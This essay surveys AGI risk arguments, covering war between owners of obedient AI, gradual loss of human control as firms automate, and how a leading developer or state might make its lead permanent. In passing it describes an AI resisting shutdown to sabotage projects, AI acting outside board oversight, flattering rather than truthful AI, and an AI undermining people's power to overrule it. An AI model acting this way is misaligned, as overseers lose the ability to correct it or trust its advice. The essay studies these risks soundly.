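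Barten and Martin also note that defenders must obey laws that attackers can ignore. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after someone had broken the law. If an army used its AI abroad, the other country might treat this as an act of war. But defenders can cooperate openly with governments and may have more money and staff.

A commenter on Herd's post thinks these greater resources would decide the outcome, because the defenders' AI could build factories as fast as the attacker's. Suppose an attacker starts with 1 per cent of the defenders' resources and doubles them every three months. It would catch up in about 20 months if the defenders did not expand, but never if they expanded at the same rate. Herd replies that decent people would be slower to turn the Earth or the moon into a weapons factory. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing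 a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it, but he accepts that the balance between attack and defence is unknown.

A partial improvement in defence may not make the world safer. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attack has a moderate one. With a moderate attack advantage, states spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that still occur are large. With a very large attack advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and less costly. This last result would not hold for an attack that could ruin the whole world.

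The term "offence-defence balance" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can refer to how easy an attack is, how much damage it does, or how strong the incentive to attack is. Nuclear weapons make devastating attacks easy, but the threat of retaliation greatly weakens the incentive to launch one. Herd's argument therefore works only if attacks are easy and the attacker expects to escape retaliation.

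### The nuclear comparison

The world has avoided nuclear war for about eighty years, which Herd accepts is evidence against his conclusion. At least five states have had nuclear weapons since 1964. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for the next 60 years would have been about 5 per cent; at 0.1 per cent each, it would have been about 74 per cent. This suggests that nuclear states have been fairly restrained, though it cannot show that the risk was negligible.

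Herd argues that AGI would be different because it could spread to many more people and let an attacker win without being destroyed. Obedience might also remove a safeguard, since an AI that reliably followed orders would not refuse them. Herd mentions two people who refused to fire nuclear weapons when the rules required it.

A commenter questions whether more AGI owners would mean more danger, because each additional owner who wants peace would join a natural coalition against any aggressor, and having more owners watching would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Herd agrees that additional nuclear states might strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. He doubts this would work with AGI if an attacker could prevent retaliation, but thinks finding a way to guarantee retaliation might be a workable strategy.

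The owners' AIs might also advise against war. If cooperation would clearly leave most owners better off, every owner's AI could explain this, though an obedient AI would stop giving unwelcome advice if its owner told it to. Owners might be less tempted to attack if they had agreed to share the gains from a fast-growing economy. Herd thinks such a bargain could stabilise relations among a few owners, who could then work together to stop AGI from spreading. He is less hopeful about a world with many owners, some of whom would be irrational.

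### Five owners and a hundred

A simple calculation shows how much the number of owners could matter. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance per year of launching a ruinous attack, and they act independently. With n owners, the chance of at least one attack within 20 years is

1 − 0.99^(20n).

The chance that at least one owner attacks is about 63 per cent with five owners and almost 100 per cent with a hundred. A hundred owners would be no more dangerous than five only if each were about twenty times less likely to attack. The deterrent effect the commenter describes would therefore have to be very strong.

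The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the results change a great deal under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk over 20 years, five owners | Risk over 20 years, a hundred owners |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks, no defence | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Defence stops 90% of attacks | 10% | 86% |
| Defence stops 99% of attacks | 1% | 18% |
| Attacks happen only in crises | 50% | 64% |
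| Either everyone attacks or no one does | 18% | 18% |

Defence greatly reduces the risk, but it has to be much more effective when there are many owners. To keep the risk below 10 per cent, defenders would have to stop about 90 per cent of attacks if there were five owners and about 99.5 per cent if there were a hundred. The software model suggests that such a high rate might be possible for some kinds of cyberattack, but there is no comparable evidence for biological weapons.

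In the last two rows, the owners do not act independently. In the crisis row, one year in twenty is a crisis on average, and each owner then has a 20 per cent chance of attacking. Each owner's average risk is still 1 per cent a year, but the attacks cluster in crisis years, so going from five owners to a hundred adds much less danger than it would if they acted independently. In the last row, a shared cause makes all the owners attack in the same year, so the number of owners no longer affects the chance of an attack. Similar AI systems that gave similar advice might produce this pattern. But defenders who could stop one attack might not be able to stop a hundred at once.

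Owners would also differ in how likely they were to attack. If 95 of the hundred would never attack and the other five each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of doing so, the risk would be the same as with five owners. A single owner with a 10 per cent yearly chance would alone create a risk of about 88 per cent over 20 years. Herd's fifth premise therefore requires only that AGI reach at least one ruthless person and that defence against that person fail.

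An owner could order a takeover without having evil aims. Barten and Martin expect some owners to do so because they believe their AI would run the world better. Others might attack because they fear a rival is about to.

### Whether value alignment would help

Herd's argument would fail if every AGI were value-aligned, because a value-aligned AI would refuse to launch a ruinous attack. Aligning most of them this way would not be enough. If 95 of a hundred owners had value-aligned AI and five had obedient AI with the same 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack, the risk would still be 63 per cent, unless the 95 systems could stop the other five.

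Stopping them might require the value-aligned systems to act against people's wishes. One commenter on Herd's post imagines a well-meaning AI that sabotages dangerous projects even though most people do not believe they are dangerous. People would try to shut it down, and it might fight them because it expected humanity to die if it lost. The commenter also worries that nobody could correct such an AI if its developers chose the wrong values.

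Few owners would have a selfish reason to choose value alignment. Each would prefer its rivals' AI to refuse to attack while its own remained obedient. An owner that switched alone would give up power and still be exposed to attack by the others. An agreement to switch together would require owners to check one another's systems and make sure that nobody removed the new values later. Herd cannot think of any alignment method that would work for value alignment but not for obedience, so an owner that learned to build a value-aligned AI could also build an obedient one.

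A greedy developer might sell AI that refuses to help customers build weapons, since a customer's attack could ruin the developer too. But it would have much less reason to put the same limits on the AI it keeps for itself.

Herd thinks some owners might still choose value alignment out of generosity or desperation. In the best outcome he can see, good people control the first obedient AGI, use it to stop others from building more, and then have it help them develop a value-aligned successor. But whoever had already gained the power to stop everyone else would decide whether to develop that successor.

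## Gradual loss of human influence under competition

Competition could push people to hand over their decisions to AI permanently, even if nobody wanted that outcome. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked and no owner ever attacked anyone.

### A web of automated companies

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told an early version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software companies start selling an AI management assistant. Its advice is so good that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and raw materials, begin trading mainly with each other because they can make deals faster than people can. With robots that make almost anything, they form what Critch calls a "production web", which needs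 nothing from companies outside it. They replace their last workers and pay them generously to retire.

People benefit at first because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But this also protects the companies, since nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Governments can't follow the trades, which now take place in digital currencies. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims threaten them, they depend on the factories for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

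Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with trading programs that transform the economy in about a year. In another version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract more of the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, and Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough to stop the process.

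### Why each owner automates

When readers questioned the story, Critch described one company's decision in more detail. Its AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, and it starts to lose business to rivals that don't hold them. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but this company's board tells its AI to stop checking in, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely.

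An invented example shows why wanting to keep human control is not enough. Ten equal firms share a yearly profit of 100. A firm that drops its meetings works 20 per cent faster and wins a proportionally larger share. Dropping them also makes the economy slightly harder for people to control, which costs each of the ten owners the equivalent of 1. The table shows what one owner gets.

| | The other nine keep their meetings | The other nine drop them |
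|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its meetings** | 10 | −0.5 |
| **It drops its meetings** | 10.8 | 0 |

Each owner does better by dropping the meetings whatever the others do, so all ten drop them and get 0, when each would have got 10 if all had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The outcome depends on greedy choice, in which each owner weighs their extra profit against their own loss of 1 and ignores the total loss of 9 to the other owners. People who own no firm also lose influence, and get none of the profit.

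An unselfish owner could keep its meetings anyway, but its profit would fall to about 8.5 while its rivals each earned more than 10. It would have less to invest every year, and the greedier firms would gradually take over its market.

At first, a board could restart its meetings and lose only a few contracts. Later, the people who understood the business will have retired, and there may be nobody to replace them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over the work. Eventually all the firms would have to return to human control at the same time, while people relied on them for food and electricity. In one of Critch's scenarios, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

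*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. Dependence alone doesn't meet that standard. People depend on electricity grids, for example, but can still vote to change who runs them.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. These institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate, because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

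In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because firms need their work, and that spending gives firms a reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but AI could take over nearly all tasks. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be a poor sign that people were safe from such a collapse.

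Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such a belief alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now slip into similar behaviour after only a few lines of prompting.

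States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators a reason to keep some public support. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and army would need its citizens even less. It could keep holding elections but would lose little by ignoring the voters.

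One institution may not be able to correct another. If a government taxed the profits of AI and paid everyone an income, for instance, the danger would move from the economy to the state, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion in favour of more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Both could count as catastrophes if permanent, but only absolute disempowerment would be obvious to the people living through it.

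### What kind of alignment the argument needs

Kulveit assumes intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that his argument would depend on AI being misaligned if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

An obedient AI can weaken other people's influence without anyone intending it. The 2025 paper *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines how an assistant that helps one user can leave a bystander with less power over what happens next. The assistant may be perfectly aligned with its user, but nobody has asked it to protect the bystander.

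It is harder to explain how the owners would lose control. In an exchange with Critch below the original post, alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition explains why companies produce as much as they can, but not why their shareholders never receive the proceeds. An obedient AI could maximize a company's output and still hand over the profits when asked. If oxygen were running out, it would tell the board. If an AI instead kept the board happy from day to day while moving further and further from what the board really wants, Christiano would consider that a standard case of misalignment.

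Critch's story gives him some support. It describes the companies' real objectives as large, opaque sets of numbers that training has adjusted to produce good business results. Such objectives might never have matched what the owners wanted.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors can build up. If 1 means perfect alignment, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This comparison assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. The board meetings were supposed to correct them, but competition ended the meetings.

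Another reader suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much work the meetings require. If a small team could keep the AI on course in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and competition is mainly to blame when the board gives up the meetings. If correcting the AI takes a large part of the human effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned, and better alignment methods would help more than reducing competition.

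Competition may not remove slightly misaligned AI from the market. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (November 2026) presents an economic model in which AI controllers each run several firms and can divert AI capacity from useful work to a flawed measure of success. At a given level of risk, more diversion reduces output and human welfare. It also lowers wages, which offsets part of the firms' losses and gives them less reason to object. But the harm in this model begins with misaligned AI, so it supports Christiano's diagnosis as well as Critch's worry.

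*The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 paper, argues that the same loss of control could happen without competition. It argues that even a single AI devoted to people's welfare could rationally bring this about, because people's power to overrule it hinders it whatever its goal. If that is right, ending the race would not remove the danger, and even some attempts at value alignment could fail to protect human control.

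### Whether owners would keep their share

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that they could still own property. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the machines, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn money, governments can tax it heavily. Owners would also still be the customers, so companies and AI-made culture would have to appeal to them. Davidson expects this to give enormous power to a small number of people rather than take it away from everyone. That outcome would be closer to permanent rule by a small group than to Critch's story.

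Owners who spent money on human needs might still lose ground to owners who reinvested almost everything. Suppose that owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, and that one owner reinvests a smaller share, s. If everyone earns the same steady return, then by the time the economy has grown G times larger, this owner keeps the following fraction of its original share:

G^(s/0.99 − 1).

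| Share of income the owner reinvests | Fraction kept after 100-fold growth | Fraction kept after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano used the 95 per cent case to argue that this kind of competition works very slowly. He estimated the loss after 10,000-fold growth at about half, but on these assumptions it is only about a third. He also thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a tiny part of such a large economy. If it instead cost half of an owner's income, the owner would end up about 100 times richer but with almost no influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

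Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined a group in one country that builds companies interested only in growth. A rival country copies them to keep up, and the growth-minded companies in both countries then cooperate better with each other than the two countries do. Christiano asked why such companies would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence. He also doubted that the companies would cooperate this way, because an American firm that gave its discoveries to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them. They did not settle this, so Critch's story lacks a clear reason why owners who care about human welfare would lose.

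The table also assumes that property stays secure. Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and argued that the state would need people less and less. Losing one's savings would also be worse than it is today, because a person whose work had no value could not earn them back.

Even secure ownership might not bring control. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which collects money in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English and French kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters executed one English king and drove out another, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. On this view, the history of monarchy is a better model for a violent AI takeover than for a gradual one. The reader did see one gradual element, since aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire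 and were sometimes sincerely persuaded to give up power. AI that produced most of what people read could have a similar effect.

### Whether owners could agree to stop

In the ten-firm example, a binding rule that every firm must keep its meetings would raise each owner's payoff from 0 to 10, so the owners have a strong reason to agree on one. Davidson thinks they could agree, because only a few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and they deal with each other repeatedly. If alignment is solved, truthful AI could warn them in time and help them negotiate.

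A commenter on Critch's post made a similar argument about states. The United States and China already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. AI advisers would tell the leaders of both countries that they would die if the process continued. Both countries are also far enough ahead of smaller states to give up a lot and still stay ahead. The commenter concluded that reasonably good intent alignment would remove most of the risk in Critch's scenarios.

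This is a strong reply, but it works by ending the unregulated race. Critch blames the outcome on a failure to bargain, and mentions that competition law can stop companies from making such bargains. One of Kulveit's defenders added that any deal has to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to divide them. Leaders might also knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if their AI would take over afterwards. A greedy owner has little reason to refuse, because the loss would fall mostly on later generations.

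The warning might also never come. Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view. In this scenario, companies learn that customers prefer AI that flatters them. Truthful AI makes the companies look bad, so they stop offering it and come to believe their own excuses. People who still warn of the danger seem to be making a political attack. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, this honesty might carry over to other subjects, and the companies' own employees would want honest advice. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

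Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and could put millions of AI researchers to work on it. They could respond this way only while those who notice the problem still have enough power to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt it, for example, if voters demanded a halt to automation while governments still needed their support.

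Competition might protect people for a time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that need human cooperation and compete to get it. They offer people a growing share of the gains, much as employers bid up wages, until the winner is no better off than the losers. Once the systems no longer need people, human cooperation is worth nothing to them, however many systems there are. Even systems that care about people may not support them, because each would prefer that another did so. This is a mathematical version of Kulveit and colleagues' main claim, but it applies to AI systems that bargain for themselves. Obedient systems would bargain for their owners, who would still have reasons to keep people alive.

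### Estimates and evidence

In 2021 Critch estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that competing cultures would gradually give up control of AI this century until humanity died out. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3 per cent chance. By 2024, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he saw about a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He thought they would most likely lose control between 2030 and 2040 and die out between 2040 and 2050. These are personal judgements, and Davidson, who is also informed, made a very different guess.

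Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, relies on reasoning and historical comparisons, not experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to a test by looking for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models in real life. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Teams whose work is cheaper but reflects human values less well could still displace people working without AI. Evidence about individual users can show whether the first step is happening, but not whether competing companies would later lose control of their AI.

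Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and how much voting still influences policy. The first two could rise a lot while owners remained firmly in charge. It would be more revealing to see what happens when a board tries to take a decision back from its AI, and how much business the company loses as a result.

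## Whether a lead can be made permanent

When several actors have comparable AI systems, the dangers include a gradual loss of human influence and war between the owners of obedient AI. If one developer got far enough ahead, it might rule alone instead. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term that Mateusz, in an essay on AI races written at the research group Convergence Analysis, traces to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines it as an actor having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have such an advantage without wanting to dominate the world.

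The advantage that makes a lead permanent could be military, if the leader could defeat every rival and prevent retaliation. It could be economic, if the leader's output grew so far beyond everyone else's that no coalition could match its spending. Or it could be control of an input that every rival needs, such as advanced chips, so that rivals could not build comparable AI even if they knew how. One form can lead to another, because a rich leader can buy chips and weapons, and a leader with overwhelming weapons can seize chip factories.

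Being much stronger than an opponent is not always enough to prevail. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values by morally acceptable means, and points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have still driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. A modern army could easily conquer the island if it did not care who died, so a smaller advantage might be decisive for a greedy developer.

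Mateusz also describes lesser advantages, such as being able to win a war, but only with heavy losses, or to negotiate better terms. Rivals of a country with this kind of lead would keep their own AI projects and could still catch up.

### What a seven-week lead is worth

Suppose a leader's AI makes its research ten times as fast, and its nearest rival gets the same speed-up seven weeks later. By then the leader has made 70 weeks of ordinary progress. After that, the size of the lead depends on how fast each of them works. The table shows the leader's advantage in weeks of ordinary progress.

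| Weeks since the leader sped up | Both stay at ten times normal speed | Rival copies the leader and works at fifteen times | Each doubles its speed every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 14 | 70 | 35 | 140 |
| 21 | 70 | 0 | 280 |
| 28 | 70 | 0 | 560 |

If the leader and the rival both stay at ten times normal speed, the gap stops growing but does not close. A rival that saves time by copying, however, can close it in 14 weeks. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing, even though the rival is never more than seven weeks behind on the calendar. The gap can also shrink without copying. If the easy discoveries ran out after 14 weeks and the leader returned to normal speed, the rival would be only seven ordinary weeks behind by week 21.

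If AI research moved as fast as it does with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a two-month lead would be worth almost nine years of progress on algorithms by human researchers. But better algorithms do not defeat a rival on their own. The leader would have to use them to gain weapons, factories or control of the chip supply before its rival caught up, or sabotage the rival's project.

### How long leads have lasted so far

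Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

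These figures count models, and the leading company has changed less often than the leading model because a company that replaces its own model stays in the lead. By the central estimates in Epoch's table of scores, OpenAI's models held first place from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. In another edition of the table, Google also leads for two weeks in February and March.

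The scores are also too imprecise to show who is ahead in a close race. Epoch AI estimates that they have risen by an average of about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a seven-week lead amounts to about 2 points. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, but the range of uncertainty for each was more than 10 points wide.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far ahead of everyone else a leader can be. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The recent gap in scores is about 8 points, which would take about six months to close at the average pace, so the estimate of the lag depends somewhat on the method.

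At ten times the normal pace, even a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of ordinary progress. But the index covers a period when people still did most AI research, and it mostly records models after their release. It cannot show how far ahead a company is internally, or how quickly a rival could catch up once AI does the research.

### When an economic lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, examines when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when the gap keeps growing whatever the follower does to close it. This advantage does not necessarily let the leader command other countries, and Sytsma does not claim that it must last forever.

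The model tracks the gaps between two blocs of countries in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Copying and catch-up investment tend to close each gap, but the gaps also widen each other. Wide use of AI provides experience that improves it, better AI spreads further, and the extra income buys more hardware.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Let a be the yearly rate at which the quality gap would close by itself, and b the rate for the gap in use. Let β be how strongly wider use improves quality, and ρ how strongly better quality widens use. When a and b are both positive, an early lead fades if

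ab > βρ

and grows if βρ is larger. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.0625 and the right side 0.005, so the lead fades. In another, a and b are 0.2 and both feedbacks are 0.9, so 0.04 is far below 0.81 and the lead grows.

A lead can therefore become self-sustaining without an intelligence explosion. If there is one, a becomes negative and the quality gap widens by itself.

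A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also protect the lead, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres that a poorer follower cannot afford. In the simulations, nearly all the extreme leads that arose without an intelligence explosion depended on such reinvestment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

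| Head start | Investment | The lead fades | The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Adjusts quickly | 20% | 46% |
| 3 months | Adjusts slowly | 24% | 39% |
| 24 months | Adjusts quickly | 22% | 62% |
| 24 months | Adjusts slowly | 20% | 58% |

In the remaining simulations, the lead was self-sustaining but had not grown as large. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Whether a lead lasted depended much more on how strongly it reinforced itself than on its initial length.

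These percentages are shares of simulations, not probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma drew the quality gap's annual growth rate at random from an even spread between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive rate means AI progress is self-reinforcing, so about five-eighths of the simulations had such progress from the start. Of the simulations where the income gap reached 100-fold, 96 per cent had self-reinforcing progress. Based on the expected number of simulations of each type, roughly 78 per cent of those with self-reinforcing progress reached that gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

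The most important input is also partly a guess about secrecy. To set the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra software speed would remain an advantage after leaks and copying. If only a tenth remained, the same calculation would give about 0.2. The study can show that leads last when little leaks, but it can't show how much would leak.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and access to hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it. Acting earlier helped more. The model leaves out war, alliances and failures of alignment. It also assumes that the follower does not try harder to catch up as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some leads that grow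 without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler route. If AGI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate then rises with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

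Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. With ordinary exponential growth at the same rate, a country that starts with 60 per cent of world output keeps 60 per cent. Under this equation its share rises, as the table shows for a leader that starts with 60 per cent and a bloc of all other countries that starts with 40.

| Growth of the leader's output | Growth of the others' output | Leader's share of the world |
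|---|---|---|
| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 86% |
| 100-fold | 2.9-fold | 98% |

The equation has output reaching infinity in a finite time, so it can describe growth only before physical limits take effect. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a gain like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would raise this to about 70 per cent. Britain's share rose about eightfold. Since a 25 per cent share cannot rise that much, the comparable gain is an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's, which would give 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than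 half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Forethought imagines that every country's output might at first fall to a third of its previous level. If output later doubled every year, the leader would recover from this loss in less than two years. A leader that could withstand the loss could also demand better terms for continuing to trade.

Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to make discoveries that others can adopt. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the last century by using existing technology. Commercial competition would spread AI technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by helping foreign factories, such as those in Germany, build advanced robots. The robots in Germany could then build more robots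 there.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Even then, the lead might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by being first to claim most of the solar system's resources. These far exceed the Earth's, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. But rivals would have strong reason to claim their own share before the leader took most of it.

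### What leaks and what can be kept

Followers can sometimes catch up without stealing anything. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Rivals can also learn from products on sale, by training their own systems on an AI's answers or by taking apart chips and robots.

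Spies and departing staff can take a company's secrets. Automated research could reduce this problem. If AI made the important discoveries, a company could let very few people see them, and it would have fewer employees for a rival to hire or bribe. But automation would also make a successful theft more valuable, because the thief could use one stolen model to do the work of a whole research staff.

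A rival that stole the leader's model would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies. Buying up computing power may therefore protect a lead better than secrecy does. A leader could afford to outbid its rivals if better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. But it would have to keep buying, since rivals would still have their existing chips and factories would go on making new ones.

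Slow industrial growth helps followers in another way. Suppose two countries have equal industries, and one begins automated growth a year before the other. When the second country starts, the leader's industry will be twice as large if industry doubles every year, but about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every month. An intelligence explosion confined to software could end before the leader had built much, and its rivals would then get similar AI while most of the world's factories were still outside the leader's control.

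### A company

A company has some advantages over a country in keeping a lead. It can refuse sales that would help rivals copy it, while a country's many companies compete to make such sales. But a company owns a tiny part of the world's industry, and its rivals in the same country are usually only a few months behind.

Forethought works out what a company would need to do to outgrow the world. The company would first have to monopolise frontier AI, perhaps by being the first to automate research and then buying most of the available computing power. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before it lost that monopoly. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and kept its monopoly for nine months would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

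Forethought expects physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Forethought later decided it should have considered the more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which would make faster doubling more plausible. It still calls this outcome unlikely.

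A government would also have to let the company do all this. Even in an unregulated race, a state could seize factories that threatened its power, and a company depends on a state to protect its property. A company therefore seems unlikely to make its lead permanent on its own. It would have a better chance if its leaders used obedient AI to take control of a government.

### A state

A permanent lead is more plausible for a state than for a company. A state has an army, can tax a whole economy and can forbid exports. It can also combine the computing power of its companies, as the American government does in *AI 2027*. And the US lead over China may be longer than the usual lead of one American company over another.

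It is harder for a state to stop its own companies from spreading the technology. In an unregulated race, it would not restrict them, so a greedy company would sell abroad whenever doing so increased its profits. Forethought thinks a state would be most likely to try to stop them if a small group seized power, or if a bloc such as the United States and its allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Existing export controls on AI chips are a small step in that direction.

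A bloc could also break apart. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that the risk is lower for a single country because its government can stop part of its economy from splitting off.

A rival with nuclear weapons could still threaten terrible retaliation even if it had only 1 per cent of world output, so the leader would need a way to prevent retaliation as well as economic dominance. Rivals could see their share of the world economy shrinking for years before they became powerless, and might attack while they still could. A sudden military advantage would give them less warning, but the leader would have to be sure it would work without ever having used it in a war.

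## Whether a leader would stop its rivals

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, a dangerous rival, did not test one until August 1949. American leaders did not use this four-year lead to attack the Soviet Union or make it give up its bomb project.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The table gives declassified figures for the United States and later estimates for the Soviet Union.

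| End of year | American weapons | Soviet weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

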